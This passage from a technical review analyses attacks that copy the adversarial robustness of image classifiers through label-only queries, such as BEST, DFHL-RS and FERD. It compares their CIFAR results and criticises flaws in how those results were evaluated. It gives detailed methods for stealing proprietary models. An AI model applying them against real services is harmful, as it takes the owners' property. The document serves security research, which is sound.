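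Yuan and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison of the images. They queried a CIFAR-10 target with CIFAR-100 images altered into either uncertain or adversarial examples, and requested a fresh hard label for each altered image. With a ResNet-18 clone, uncertain examples gave 43.98% clean accuracy and 15.78% accuracy under PGD, while adversarial examples gave 34.76% and 20.32%. With a MobileNetV2 clone, uncertain examples gave 48.84% and 14.86%, while adversarial examples gave 35.46% and 21.00%. The kind of image alone is therefore enough to produce the trade-off, with uncertain examples giving higher clean accuracy but lower robustness.

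### CIFAR-100

With 100 classes, the thief's 5,000 images provide about 50 per class. The target, again an adversarially trained ResNet-18, has 56.58% clean accuracy and 24.82% accuracy under AutoAttack. The BEST clone reaches 44.38% clean accuracy (78% of the target's) and 13.74% under AutoAttack (55% of the target's), so it retains less of the target's performance than on CIFAR-10.

The baselines with hard labels show the same pattern as on CIFAR-10. At its peak, ARD is nearly as robust as BEST, at 13.66%, but its clean accuracy is only 33.64%. Its robustness drops to 10.44% by the last epoch. With a MobileNet clone, ARD is again more robust than BEST, at 14.64% compared with 12.20%.

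Soft labels made the baselines much worse here. The ARD clone fell to 13.32% clean and 2.04% robust accuracy, and some VGG clones ended at 1%, the level of random guessing. Li and colleagues suggest that learning from the full list of scores introduces more noise. Goldblum and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary distillation, without an attacker's restrictions, so a shortage of images can't be the whole explanation. Their WideResNet teacher had 59.9% clean and 28.36% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, but a MobileNetV2 student trained on its outputs for clean images reached only 25.54% and 1.30%. BEST avoids the problem by never using soft labels.

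### How much depends on the thief's resources

The thief in these experiments had several advantages. The thief's images came from the CIFAR-10 test set, so they closely resembled the target's training data, and the clone started from a network pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a public set of small photographs. Li and colleagues varied these conditions for a ResNet-18 clone of the ResNet-18 target. STL-10, in the table below, is another set of photographs, which they consider the closest to CIFAR-10. All figures are from the most robust epoch.

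| Images and starting conditions | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pre-trained clone, random changes | 71.24% | 29.20% |
| The same, without pre-training | 60.84% | 20.72% |
| The same as the top row, without random changes | 65.54% | 21.02% |
| STL-10 | 63.48% | 22.26% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.82% | 19.96% |
| SVHN | 40.36% | 15.10% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 73.30% | 32.72% |
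| CIFAR-10 and STL-10 | 74.46% | 33.50% |

Without pre-training, the clone loses more than 10 points of clean accuracy and 8 of robust accuracy. Ordinary pre-training may make clones rely on fragile features, but its benefits outweigh any such harm here. Without random data augmentation, the clone loses about 8 points of robust accuracy at its peak and another 2.6 by the last epoch. BEST's stability during training therefore depends partly on augmentation as well as on uncertain examples.

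The less the attacker's images resemble the target's data, the worse the clone becomes. Replacing CIFAR-10 with STL-10 lowers robust accuracy by 7 points, and using house numbers from SVHN lowers it by 14. An attacker can still learn something about the target's boundaries from pictures of unrelated objects. The SVHN clone classifies 40% of CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles correctly, four times the rate of guessing, and retains almost a third of the target's robust accuracy.

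More images help, even from a different dataset. Adding 5,000 STL-10 images to the 5,000 from CIFAR-10 raised robust accuracy by 4.3 points, although STL-10 alone gave a much weaker clone. The larger set also means more queries per epoch, which may account for part of the gain. Images from the target's own training set are especially useful. Adding 1,000 of them raised clean accuracy by 2.64 points and robust accuracy by 1.88.

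The choice of network for the clone has a smaller effect:

| Clone architecture | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet | 74.30% | 31.22% |
| ResNet-18 | 71.24% | 29.20% |
| VGG | 66.84% | 26.76% |
| MobileNet | 68.50% | 25.72% |

The WideResNet clone does better than the ResNet-18 clone even though the target is a ResNet-18, so capacity seems to matter more than matching the target's architecture. An attacker who doesn't know that architecture is therefore at little disadvantage and can pick a large network.

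The results with CIFAR-100 images also differ between laboratories. Both used a ResNet-18 clone, but Li and colleagues report 59.82% clean accuracy and 20.42% under PGD-20, while Yuan and colleagues' test gave 43.98% and 15.78% under PGD. Yuan and colleagues say they followed the same setting, but if their clone did not start from a pre-trained network, that difference alone could explain much of the gap. They were also promoting a competing method, which queries with "high-entropy examples" and does not limit how far an image may change.

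They criticise BEST because its images gather where the regions of all the classes meet. In a two-dimensional test with four classes, the uncertain examples moved towards this junction during the search, leaving most of the boundary between pairs of classes unexplored. With ten or a hundred classes, the junction is an even less typical part of the boundary. In practice, the perturbation budget stops many images before they reach it, as it did in the three-class example, so the four-class test probably exaggerates the problem for real photographs.

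## Stealing robustness without images or probabilities

BEST works well only if the thief has natural images that resemble the target's training data. Owners who want robustness often train on private data, such as faces or medical scans, and a thief may not find similar public images. The service may also return only hard labels. Yuan and colleagues designed their attack, Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing (DFHL-RS), for a thief in that position.

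### Why the thief can't estimate the target's gradients

A thief without images has to make some. *Efficient Data-Free Model Stealing with Label Diversity* (2024) reports that random noise often produces a clone with unacceptable performance, so data-free attacks usually train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into images. In a common design, the thief trains the generator to produce images on which the clone and the target disagree, then trains the clone on the target's outputs for those images. To improve the generator, the thief needs to know which changes to an image would increase the disagreement, which depends on the target's input gradient.

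With soft labels, the thief can estimate this gradient. If f is the target's probability for one class, u a random direction and h a small step, the slope along u is roughly

$$\frac{f(x+hu)-f(x)}{h}.$$

Suppose the probability of "cat" falls from 70.0% to 69.8% after a step of 0.01. The slope is then −0.002/0.01 = −0.2, and slopes in enough directions give an approximate gradient. MAZE and DFME, two data-free attacks from 2021, train their generators with gradients estimated this way.

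With hard labels, the target returns "cat" both times, so the difference is zero. The same happens for almost every image and direction because a small step rarely crosses a decision boundary, so the generator gets almost no training signal.

Earlier attacks avoided this problem, but they were designed to copy only accuracy. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, queried the target with unrelated photographs or with hand-made pictures of overlapping shapes on a plain background. They needed about 500 times fewer queries than a previous hard-label method, which took 4 billion by Yuan and colleagues' count. Yuan and colleagues object that an attack relying on prepared shapes is not truly data-free. Dual Students trains two clones, and its generator uses one in place of the target. DFHL-RS also uses a clone in place of the target, but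 it chooses its queries to copy robustness as well as accuracy.

### High-entropy examples

The queries in DFHL-RS are images on which the clone is unsure. Yuan and colleagues call them high-entropy examples and make them by repeating the step

$$x^{t+1}=x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x H(C(x^t))\big),$$

where C(x) is the clone's list of class probabilities and H is the entropy. The search takes ten steps of α = 0.03. Nothing pulls the image back towards its starting point, so a pixel value can change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual budget. Yuan and colleagues argue that a limit serves to keep changes hard to see, which doesn't matter to a thief who is sending artificial images anyway.

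Suppose there are four classes and the clone gives cat 97% and dog, ship and truck 1% each. With natural logarithms, the entropy is

$$-0.97\ln 0.97-3\,(0.01\ln 0.01)\approx 0.03+0.14=0.17.$$

If it instead gives cat 60%, dog 38% and the other two 1% each, the entropy is about 0.31 + 0.37 + 0.09 = 0.77. The maximum, with 25% for every class, is ln 4, or 1.39. The search moves from images like the first towards images like the second, which lie near the border between cat and dog.

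Yuan and colleagues say that BEST's uncertain examples gather where all the classes meet because equal probabilities are too strict a goal, and that maximising entropy instead lets an image settle between a few similar classes. But their published loss for uncertain examples is BEST's KL(p, u), the divergence of the clone's prediction p from equal probabilities u, and lowering it is the same as raising the entropy. In their two-dimensional test, neither search had a limit and both used the same step size, so the two sets of points should have moved in the same way, but they didn't.

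One possible explanation is that the program computed the divergence in the other direction, KL(u, p), as the standard function in the software library PyTorch does. That would be a different search. For the prediction of 60% cat and 38% dog, the two searches push the logits as follows:

| Class | Probability | Raising the entropy | Lowering KL(u, p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 60% | −0.15 | −0.35 |
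| Dog | 38% | +0.08 | −0.13 |
| Ship | 1% | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| Truck | 1% | +0.04 | +0.24 |

Raising the entropy lowers cat and raises dog more than the others, which moves the image towards the cat–dog border. Lowering KL(u, p) lowers both cat and dog and raises ship and truck, which moves the image towards the point where all four classes meet.

In any case, the choice of objective matters less than the missing limit. Yuan and colleagues tested both changes with CIFAR-100 photographs as queries, a CIFAR-10 target and a MobileNetV2 clone:

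| Objective | Limit on changes | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities (BEST) | Yes | 48.84% | 14.86% |
| Entropy | Yes | 48.86% | 15.90% |
| Equal probabilities | No | 48.26% | 18.26% |
| Entropy (DFHL-RS) | No | 50.12% | 18.98% |

Removing the limit adds at least 3 points of robust accuracy with either objective, while changing the objective adds about 1 point or less. In these tests, requesting labels for the unaltered photographs and then training the clone adversarially on them gave more robustness than using high-entropy examples. That clone reached 22.64% accuracy under PGD, but only 34.42% clean accuracy.

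### Making images with the clone's help

DFHL-RS runs for 300 epochs, each with two stages. In the first stage, the thief makes a batch of 256 images for a CIFAR-10 target. Each image starts as a random vector z with a randomly chosen class y. The thief then adjusts both the vectors and the generator G to lower the cross-entropy loss

$$L_{\text{cls}}=L\big(C(G(z)),\,y\big).$$

This stage uses the clone from the previous epoch to check whether an image belongs to class y, so it needs no queries to the target. The target would be ideal for this check, but adjusting the generator would then require the target's gradients.

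The generator could learn to produce patterns that the clone assigns to the chosen class but the target doesn't recognize. Yuan and colleagues therefore make only ten updates per batch, and randomly crop and flip the images so that they don't work like adversarial examples. They also smooth the labels. With ten classes and a smoothing factor of 0.2, the generator is trained to make the clone assign 82% to the chosen class and 2% to each of the others, instead of 100% and zero.

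Choosing the classes at random doesn't guarantee a balanced batch, because the generator may fail at some classes and produce similar pictures for several different ones. With hard labels, the clone would then learn little about the neglected classes. A second loss discourages this:

$$L_{\text{div}}=\sum_j a_j\log a_j,$$

where a_j is the average probability the clone gives class j over the batch. With four classes and an average of 25% each, the loss is −1.39. If one class averages 70% and the others 10%, it rises to −0.94. The generator minimises L_cls + 3L_div. At this stage the clone should be fairly sure about each image, and only the average over the batch should be spread evenly. The search for uncertainty comes later.

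The thief adds each finished batch to a memory bank, which holds 76,800 images by the last epoch. The bank is meant to prevent catastrophic forgetting. The generated images depend on the clone and change as it improves, so training only on the latest batch could undo what the clone had learned from earlier ones.

The second stage trains the clone. The thief draws 256 images at random from the bank, changes them with crops, flips, rotations and noise, and runs the ten-step entropy search on them. The thief then sends the resulting images to the target, records the hard labels it returns, and trains the clone on these images and labels with cross-entropy. The thief repeats this 500 times per epoch. Older images are used more often because they are in the bank for more of the draws. On average, the clone trains on altered versions of an image from the first epoch about 3,100 times, compared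 with fewer than two times for an image from the last epoch.

Yuan and colleagues removed some of these components one at a time:

| Version of DFHL-RS | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.86% | 39.51% |
| Without the class-diversity loss | 76.87% | 38.87% |
| Without label smoothing | 77.10% | 38.42% |
| Without random changes while generating images | 74.99% | 36.80% |
| Without the stronger random changes before the entropy search | 77.13% | 38.66% |

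Most of these differences are too small to interpret. When Yuan and colleagues varied the number of generator updates per batch, AutoAttack accuracy was 37.58% with 3 updates, 37.72% with 5, 39.51% with 10, 36.58% with 15 and 37.56% with 20. They attribute the peak to too few updates giving poor images and too many overfitting the clone. The rise from 15 to 20 doesn't fit that explanation, and it suggests that runs vary by a point or more. Only the random changes during generation have a noticeably larger effect. The ablations don't include a version without the memory bank, so its contribution is unknown.

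### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For the main comparison, the target and the clone were both ResNet-18s, and the target had standard adversarial training with PGD. The other data-free attacks in the table keep the generator and the memory bank but train the clone differently:

| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 82.57% | 50.92% | 47.91% |
| Clone, high-entropy examples (DFHL-RS) | 77.86% | 39.87% | 39.51% |
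| Clone, uncertain examples | 74.24% | 34.80% | 34.41% |
| Clone, adversarial examples | 67.78% | 28.07% | 27.89% |
| Clone, adversarial training on labels of unaltered images | 36.15% | 11.73% | 11.43% |

The DFHL-RS clone keeps 94% of the target's clean accuracy and 82% of its robust accuracy, without a single natural image.

The last two rows differ mainly in who labels the altered images. When the thief queries with adversarial examples, the target labels each one. In the adversarial training version, the thief queries only the unaltered image and assumes that its label holds throughout the box around it. This assumption made almost no difference to clean accuracy with natural photographs, but it lowers clean accuracy by more than 30 points with synthetic images, perhaps because many of them lie close to one of the target's boundaries, so the target's label changes within the box.

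On CIFAR-100, the target's accuracy is 56.76% on clean images and 26.84% under AutoAttack. The DFHL-RS clone reaches 51.94% and 19.30%, so it retains 92% of the clean accuracy but only 72% of the robust accuracy. Under PGD-100 it scores 19.88%, against 14.06% for uncertain examples and 13.00% for adversarial ones. Its lead over uncertain examples is slightly larger than on CIFAR-10, but its lead over adversarial examples shrinks from about 12 points to 7.

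The clone's architecture matters little as long as the network is large enough. When copying the same CIFAR-10 target, a ResNet-34 clone scored 39.97% under AutoAttack and a WideResNet clone 40.33%, both within a point of the ResNet-18 clone. A MobileNetV2 clone scored 33.19%, with 73.50% clean accuracy. This drop is more likely due to MobileNetV2's limited capacity than to its larger difference in architecture from the target, which is the explanation Yuan and colleagues give. The WideResNet also differs from the target, yet it did slightly better than a clone with the target's own architecture.

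### Why it beats an attack with natural images

Yuan and colleagues also ran BEST, with natural proxy images, against the CIFAR-10 target. Its clone had 67.31% clean accuracy and 27.27% accuracy under PGD-100, the latter 12.6 points below the DFHL-RS clone. This doesn't show that images generated with the help of a half-trained clone work better than photographs, which would be surprising, because the two methods also differ in how many queries and images they use. In Li and colleagues' standard setup, BEST makes at most a million queries, all of them altered versions of 5,000 photographs, while DFHL-RS makes 38.4 million from a bank that grows to 76,800 images.

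The data-free clone trained on uncertain examples combines BEST's kind of query with the synthetic images and large budget of DFHL-RS, and it scores 34.80% under PGD-100. So 7.5 of the 12.6 points come from changing the images and budget together, and the other 5.1 come from replacing uncertain examples with high-entropy ones.

The query budget is probably the more important factor in those 7.5 points. Halving the number of queries lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 3.1 points when Yuan and colleagues used smaller batches, 4.3 when they used fewer training steps per epoch and 4.8 when they used fewer epochs. Going from 38.4 million queries to one million takes more than five halvings. If each one lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points, the DFHL-RS clone would be less robust than BEST's. Nobody has run that test, and the loss per halving might shrink or grow as the budget falls. Doubling the batch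 size brought almost no improvement, so the method seems close to its ceiling at the default budget.

An attacker with a few thousand suitable photographs and a tight query limit therefore has no good reason to prefer DFHL-RS, whose advantage is that it works without photographs.

### What full access to the model adds

Distillation researchers have studied the same shortage of images with an open, or "white-box", teacher, whose parameters and gradients they can use freely. A typical case is an owner who wants a small robust model but no longer has the large model's training data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Out of Thin Air*, trained a generator to minimise

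$$\lambda\,L(T(x),y)-(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}(T(x),S(x)),$$

where T and S are the outputs of teacher and student. The first term rewards images that the teacher assigns to the chosen class y, and the second rewards images on which the student still disagrees with the teacher. The student then learns to give the teacher's soft labels on adversarial versions of these images, as in ARD.

Wang and colleagues noticed that the first term can be harmful, because a very confident teacher's soft labels reveal little about the other classes. They set λ to 1 divided by the product of the number of classes and the teacher's average confidence. With ten classes, λ is 0.2 when the average confidence is 50% and falls toward 0.1 as it approaches 100%, which gives the second term more relative weight in training the generator. They also soften the soft labels with a temperature that starts high and falls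 as the student's confidence approaches the teacher's.

On CIFAR-10, the best fixed settings gave a ResNet-18 student 23.95% accuracy under AutoAttack. The adaptive λ raised this to 29.92%, and the adaptive temperature brought it to 32.14%, with 66.44% clean accuracy. Zi and colleagues had used the same WideResNet teacher with all the original training images, and their RSLAD method gave a ResNet-18 student 51.49%. So even someone who can see inside the teacher may lose almost 20 points of robustness without its training data.

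By that standard, DFHL-RS does surprisingly well with hard labels alone. *FERD* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with white-box methods under the same conditions, using a WideResNet-34-10 teacher and ResNet-18 students. In the table below, DERD learns from one accurate teacher and one robust teacher at once, and the "worst class" is the CIFAR-10 class with the lowest robust accuracy.

| Method | Access it needs | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack | Worst class, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack |
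|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DERD | Full | 73.91% | 28.61% | 11.80% | 21.01% |
| *Out of Thin Air* | Full | 67.93% | 34.48% | 12.00% | 20.21% |
| DFHL-RS | Hard labels | 74.42% | 36.39% | 18.50% | 15.23% |
| FERD | Full | 79.26% | 40.12% | 20.80% | 21.79% |

On CIFAR-10, DFHL-RS beats both earlier white-box methods and is 3.7 points behind FERD, the newest. With a MobileNetV2 student, the gap to FERD is 5.5 points. On CIFAR-100, DFHL-RS is 5 to 7 points behind all three. A single label out of 100 gives little information about how the other 99 classes compare, so full access may help more on CIFAR-100. But Yuan and colleagues reported 19.30% for their own CIFAR-100 clone, with a different target and settings, so DFHL-RS may also be capable of more than this comparison shows.

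### Unequal robustness across classes

A student's robustness can differ greatly between classes, which an average doesn't show. In the comparison above, the DFHL-RS student withstands AutoAttack on 36.39% of CIFAR-10 images, but on only 18.50% of those in its weakest class. The student from *Out of Thin Air* withstands it on 34.48% of all images and 12.00% of those in its weakest class. Li, Lu and colleagues found that data-free students are weak on the same classes as their teacher, and that the gaps between classes widen during distillation.

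The students they examined had trained on equal numbers of synthetic images per class. FERD generates more images of the less robust classes. It attacks the synthetic images with PGD-20 and measures the teacher's margin on each, which is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other. It then averages the margins for each class, reverses their signs, and applies a softmax to get sampling probabilities. If three classes have average margins of −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, they get 45%, 33% and 22% of the new images. On CIFAR-10, the least robust class received 31.4%, about three times an equal share.

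The wrong classes that attacks aim for are uneven too, because some are much easier to reach from a given starting class. FERD deals with this in two ways. It trains the generator so that the fragile features of an image, as measured inside the teacher, don't favour any particular class. It also changes the adversarial search, which maximises

$$\mathrm{KL}(T(x),T(x'))-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}(u,T(x')),\qquad \gamma=0.5.$$

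The first term moves the altered image x′ away from the teacher's original answer, as an ordinary adversarial search does. The second keeps the teacher's new answer spread over all the classes. The result is a cross between an adversarial example and an uncertain one. The divergence is taken in the direction that pulls x′ towards the point where all classes meet. Yuan and colleagues saw that pull as a weakness in queries used for stealing, but here it keeps the student from being trained against attacks in only a few directions.

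Reweighting the classes has the clearest effect on the weakest one. Without it, AutoAttack accuracy on that class falls from 20.80% to 17.20%, while removing either of the other two components lowers it by less than a percentage point. The worst-class figures are not precise, though. AutoAttack would normally give a lower accuracy than a weaker attack, but its 20.80% is above the 19.30% minimum found with a weaker attack based on Carlini and Wagner's.

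FERD's advantage also depends on the models. With a MobileNetV2 student, its weakest class scores 20.30%, compared with 13.70% for DFHL-RS. With a ResNet-18 student and a larger teacher, WideResNet-34-20, the scores are 16.00% and 15.60%, a difference of four images in a class of 1,000. On CIFAR-100, no method protects the weakest classes. Under AutoAttack, FERD's ResNet-18 student averages 21.79% over all classes and 1.70% over the ten least robust.

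These comparisons are reliable only if the attack is strong. In the preprint of FERD, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reported that the DFHL-RS student scored 51.23% under PGD and their own student 55.10%. The conference version gives 36.99% and 42.24%. The AutoAttack averages for both methods changed by less than a point between versions, so the PGD attack in the preprint was probably too weak.

Yuan and colleagues report only averages for their stolen models. Their best CIFAR-10 clone has an average robust accuracy of 39.51%. If it is as uneven across classes as the DFHL-RS student in the FERD comparison, its robust accuracy on at least one class would be only about 20%.

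## Testing whether a clone's robustness is real and inherited

A stolen model's reported robust accuracy of 39.51% may be too high because the attack used to measure it was weak or because the experimenters reported the highest of several results. Even if the figure is accurate, the clone's robustness may come from the thief's own training procedure rather than from the target model.

### When PGD overrates a clone

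The clearest case of an inflated score is a VGG clone that Li and colleagues made with JBDA, the attack that builds new queries from the clone's gradients. They trained it on hard labels from the robust ResNet-18. At its best epoch it scores 32.06% under PGD-20, the highest of the eleven VGG clones of that target. Under AutoAttack it scores 17.36% and drops to eighth place.

The scores below compare the clone with other clones and with the targets. CW-100 is a 100-step attack that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares logits instead of probabilities.

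| Model | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-100 | AutoAttack | PGD-100 minus AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' target | 51.62% | 51.42% | 50.14% | 47.90% | 3.52 |
| JBDA clone (VGG) | 32.06% | 31.74% | 19.22% | 17.36% | 14.38 |
| ARD clone (VGG) | 30.64% | 30.60% | 29.24% | 27.90% | 2.70 |
| BEST clone (VGG) | 27.54% | 27.46% | 27.88% | 26.76% | 0.70 |
| Yuan and colleagues' target | 51.31% | 50.92% | 49.68% | 47.91% | 3.01 |
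| DFHL-RS clone (ResNet-18) | 40.07% | 39.87% | 40.64% | 39.51% | 0.36 |

Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowers the JBDA clone's score by only 0.3 points. Switching to the logit-based loss, still with 100 steps, lowers it by another 12.5. The original attack was therefore weak because of its loss function, not because it ran too few steps. This is a form of gradient masking, similar to the earlier example where large logits made the cross-entropy gradient vanish. Dividing the clone's logits by a constant and rerunning PGD would test whether large logits are the cause here too, but Li and colleagues report no such test.

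The result recurs across training runs. VGG clones made with JBDA and hard labels score 12 to 17 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20 for all four CIFAR-10 targets, and on CIFAR-100 their score falls by about half. JBDA clones that use other architectures to copy the same ResNet-18 target lose only about one point. Nobody designed the VGG clones to confuse an attacker, so masking can arise by accident when someone trains a network in an unfamiliar way.

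### What a small gap shows

The DFHL-RS clone's accuracy is only 0.36 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-100, while its target's is 3.01 points lower. PGD therefore overestimates this clone's robustness only slightly, and the clone shows none of the symptoms seen in the JBDA clone.

That is good evidence against the most common kind of masking, but it doesn't prove that 39.51% is close to the true robust accuracy. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks follow the model's gradients, as PGD does, so they could all fail on the same images. The fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. Separate scores for the four attacks would show whether it fooled the model on any images where the others failed, but neither Li and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues publish those scores.

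The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy also affects how a clone compares with its target. The DFHL-RS clone has 78% of its target's robust accuracy under PGD-100 and 82% under AutoAttack, so PGD slightly understates how much of the target's robustness the clone has. For the JBDA clone, PGD overstates it by a much larger margin, giving 62% under PGD-20 compared with only 36% under AutoAttack.

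### Choosing the best epoch

Li and colleagues tested each clone on the 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images that the thief had not used, but they also used these images to choose the clone's most robust epoch. This biases the reported score upwards, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by chance.

If ten epochs are equally robust and each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.64 points, the highest score will be about one point too high on average. The real bias is probably smaller, because the scores come from the same images and similar networks, so their errors tend to be correlated.

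Choosing the epoch by PGD-20 accuracy causes a worse problem, because it favours epochs at which the attack happens to fail. One VGG clone, trained on soft labels for ordinary images, had 13.92% clean accuracy at its chosen epoch, 10.00% accuracy under PGD-20 and 0.02% under AutoAttack. The rule picked this epoch for its apparent robustness, even though the clone's clean accuracy reached 73.50% by the last epoch.

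Using separate images for validation and final scoring solves most of this problem. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues set aside 5,000 of the attacker's images for validation and kept all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for the final scores.

The same bias can enter when researchers choose an attack's settings. Yuan and colleagues tried five different numbers of generator updates, and their headline score of 39.51% is the highest of the five results, which average 37.8%. They don't describe using separate validation images to make this choice. If most of the variation between the scores is chance, as its irregular pattern suggests, a new run would probably score closer to the average.

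### Sampling error

Even without any selection, a score measured on a limited number of images is uncertain. If a clone withstands the attack on a share p of n test images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The BEST clone scored 29.20% on 5,000 images, so its standard error is 0.64 points and its 95% interval runs from about 27.9% to 30.5%. The DFHL-RS score of 39.51% must come from a larger set, because every percentage measured on 5,000 images is a multiple of 0.02. On the full 10,000 test images, its standard error is 0.49 points and its 95% interval runs from about 38.6% to 40.5%.

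When two clones face the same images, the uncertainty of the difference depends on how often their results differ. Let b be the share of images that only the first clone withstands and c the share that only the second does. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

At each method's best epoch, the BEST clone scores 1.02 points higher under AutoAttack than the clone trained using RSLAD with hard labels, a difference of 51 images. The standard error of that difference is 0.45 points if the two clones' results differ on 10% of images, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but 0.63 points if they differ on 20%, which leaves chance plausible. Li and colleagues publish only totals, so readers can't tell how often the clones' results differ.

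These intervals also exclude random variation in training. Both teams report a single figure for each configuration, without the spread across repeated runs. A rough guide to that spread is the standard deviation of AutoAttack scores across the five generator settings, which is 1.1 points, though this includes any real effect of the settings. If repeated runs vary by nearly that much, a one-point difference between two attacks is weak evidence that one is better.

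### Correct answers or unchanged answers

Li and colleagues' formula for robust accuracy does not depend on whether the clone's label is correct, so a clone that labels every image "cat" would score 100%.

Their published figures almost certainly count correct answers instead, as Yuan and colleagues' figures do. One of the VGG clones that apparently gave every image the same label scored 10.00% under PGD and AutoAttack, not 100%.

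Some other measures can be mistaken for robustness. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation Towards Data-Free Model Stealing* (Pei et al., 2025) uses a "consistency rate" to measure how similar a clone is to its target. Transferability is the share of adversarial images made on the clone that also fool the target. Oliynyk and colleagues collected twelve extraction papers that report it, including *Careful What You Wish For*. The perturbation limits ranged from 0.01 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the scores can't be compared, and none of them measures how well a clone withstands a direct attack.

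### Errors in the published scores

One of the scores Yuan and colleagues report for BEST is almost certainly wrong. In their CIFAR-10 comparison, the BEST clone scores 27.27% under PGD-100 and 28.33% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack doesn't include that exact version of PGD, so it could miss a few images that PGD-100 breaks, but a gap of a full point is implausible. The AutoAttack score is also identical to the CW-100 score, which suggests that someone copied a value into the wrong column. The preprint and the conference version contain the same numbers.

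The CIFAR-100 half of the table has similar problems:

| CIFAR-100 model | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | CW-100 | AutoAttack | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 28.96% | 28.83% | 26.84% | 26.84% | AutoAttack equals CW-100 |
| BEST clone | 18.78% | 15.08% | 16.28% | 14.59% | PGD-20 equals the one-step FGSM score |
| Data-free clone, uncertain examples | 14.18% | 14.06% | 14.94% | 14.94% | AutoAttack equals CW-100 and exceeds PGD-100 |

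A separate table on transferred attacks gives a success rate of 71.73% for images made on a MAZE clone, although an attack with full access to the target succeeds only 49.02% of the time. The 71.73% may be a typo for 17.73%.

BEST still trails DFHL-RS on CIFAR-10. Its true AutoAttack score is probably 27.27% or less, which would make DFHL-RS's lead slightly larger. The target's CIFAR-100 score matters more, because the clone's retained robustness is calculated as a fraction of it. Li and colleagues' CIFAR-100 target fell from 27.30% under CW-100 to 24.82% under AutoAttack. If Yuan and colleagues' target fell by the same amount, its true score is about 24.4%, and the DFHL-RS clone retained 79% of the target's robustness, not 72%.

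### Point gaps and retained fractions

Taking the published scores as they stand, the choice between points and fractions can reverse a ranking:

| Attack and dataset | Target, AutoAttack | Clone, AutoAttack | Gap in points | Fraction retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEST, CIFAR-10 | 47.90% | 29.20% | 18.70 | 61% |
| BEST, CIFAR-100 | 24.82% | 13.74% | 11.08 | 55% |
| DFHL-RS, CIFAR-10 | 47.91% | 39.51% | 8.40 | 82% |
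| DFHL-RS, CIFAR-100 | 26.84% | 19.30% | 7.54 | 72% |

Both attacks work better on CIFAR-100 if judged by the gap in robustness between target and clone, but better on CIFAR-10 if judged by the fraction of the target's robustness that the clone retains. The fraction is the better guide here because the gap shrinks when the target has less robustness to copy. For example, a clone with no robustness would be only 7 points behind a target that scores 7%.

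Yuan and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 clone's scores in their abstract as "only 4.71% and 8.40% lower" than the target's. These are percentage points, but they could be mistaken for relative decreases. In relative terms, clean accuracy is 5.7% lower and robust accuracy is 17.5% lower.

Neither measure allows for the robustness a thief could have obtained without the target. Let R₀ be the robust accuracy of a model that the thief trains alone, with the same images and computing power. The share of the remaining distance that the theft covers is then

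$$\frac{R_C-R_0}{R_T-R_0},$$

where R_C and R_T are the robust accuracies of clone and target. If a thief could reach 20% alone, the BEST clone's 29.20% would cover a third of the distance to the target. If the thief could reach 29% alone, the queries would have added almost no robustness. Nobody has measured R₀ for these attacks, but two of Li and colleagues' experiments give some idea of how much robustness comes from the target.

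### Copying a target that isn't robust

BEST trains the clone on altered images called uncertain examples. Adversarial training also uses altered images, so BEST might make a clone robust even when the target is not. To check this, Li and colleagues used BEST to clone a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with standard training. The clone acquired the target's clean accuracy but was not robust to PGD-20. They conclude that their other clones' robustness came from the target, not from the uncertain examples.

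The experiment does show that the labels matter. The thief made the queries in the same way in both cases, so altered images alone aren't enough to make a clone robust.

But it doesn't show that the labels have to come from a robust target. An ordinary target often mislabels images that have been slightly altered, and a clone trained on those labels learns to do the same. A robust target usually keeps giving the right label. A thief who already knew what the original images showed could also label the altered ones correctly by reusing the original labels.

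This alternative is realistic because the target's labels would often match the true ones. The target withstands AutoAttack on about 48% of test images, so for roughly half of the thief's images, it would return the true label under any permitted change. It probably returns the true label more often than that, because the thief alters the images to confuse the clone, not the target. In all these cases, the thief learns nothing from the query that the true label would not have provided.

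The clone did learn from the target's answers, at least on ordinary images. The BEST clone gives the same label as its target on 82.12% of clean images but is right on only 71.24%, so both models give the same wrong label on at least 10.88%. The target is wrong on 17.08%, so the clone repeats at least 64% of the target's mistakes. Repeating mistakes isn't evidence of inherited robustness, because the clone trained on ordinary images with hard labels repeats at least 44% of them and has almost no robustness.

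### Stealing first and training afterwards

A thief could also steal an accurate clone and then make it robust with adversarial training. Li and colleagues tried this with five extraction methods, using a ResNet-18 for both target and clone. They report only PGD-20 scores, not AutoAttack:

| CIFAR-10 method | Clean, most robust epoch | Clean, last epoch | PGD-20, most robust epoch | PGD-20, last epoch |
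|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, then adversarial training | 63.54% | 68.58% | 30.38% | 23.41% |
| JBDA, then adversarial training | 61.96% | 68.00% | 32.92% | 24.62% |
| ARD, then adversarial training | 60.46% | 67.16% | 29.74% | 25.58% |
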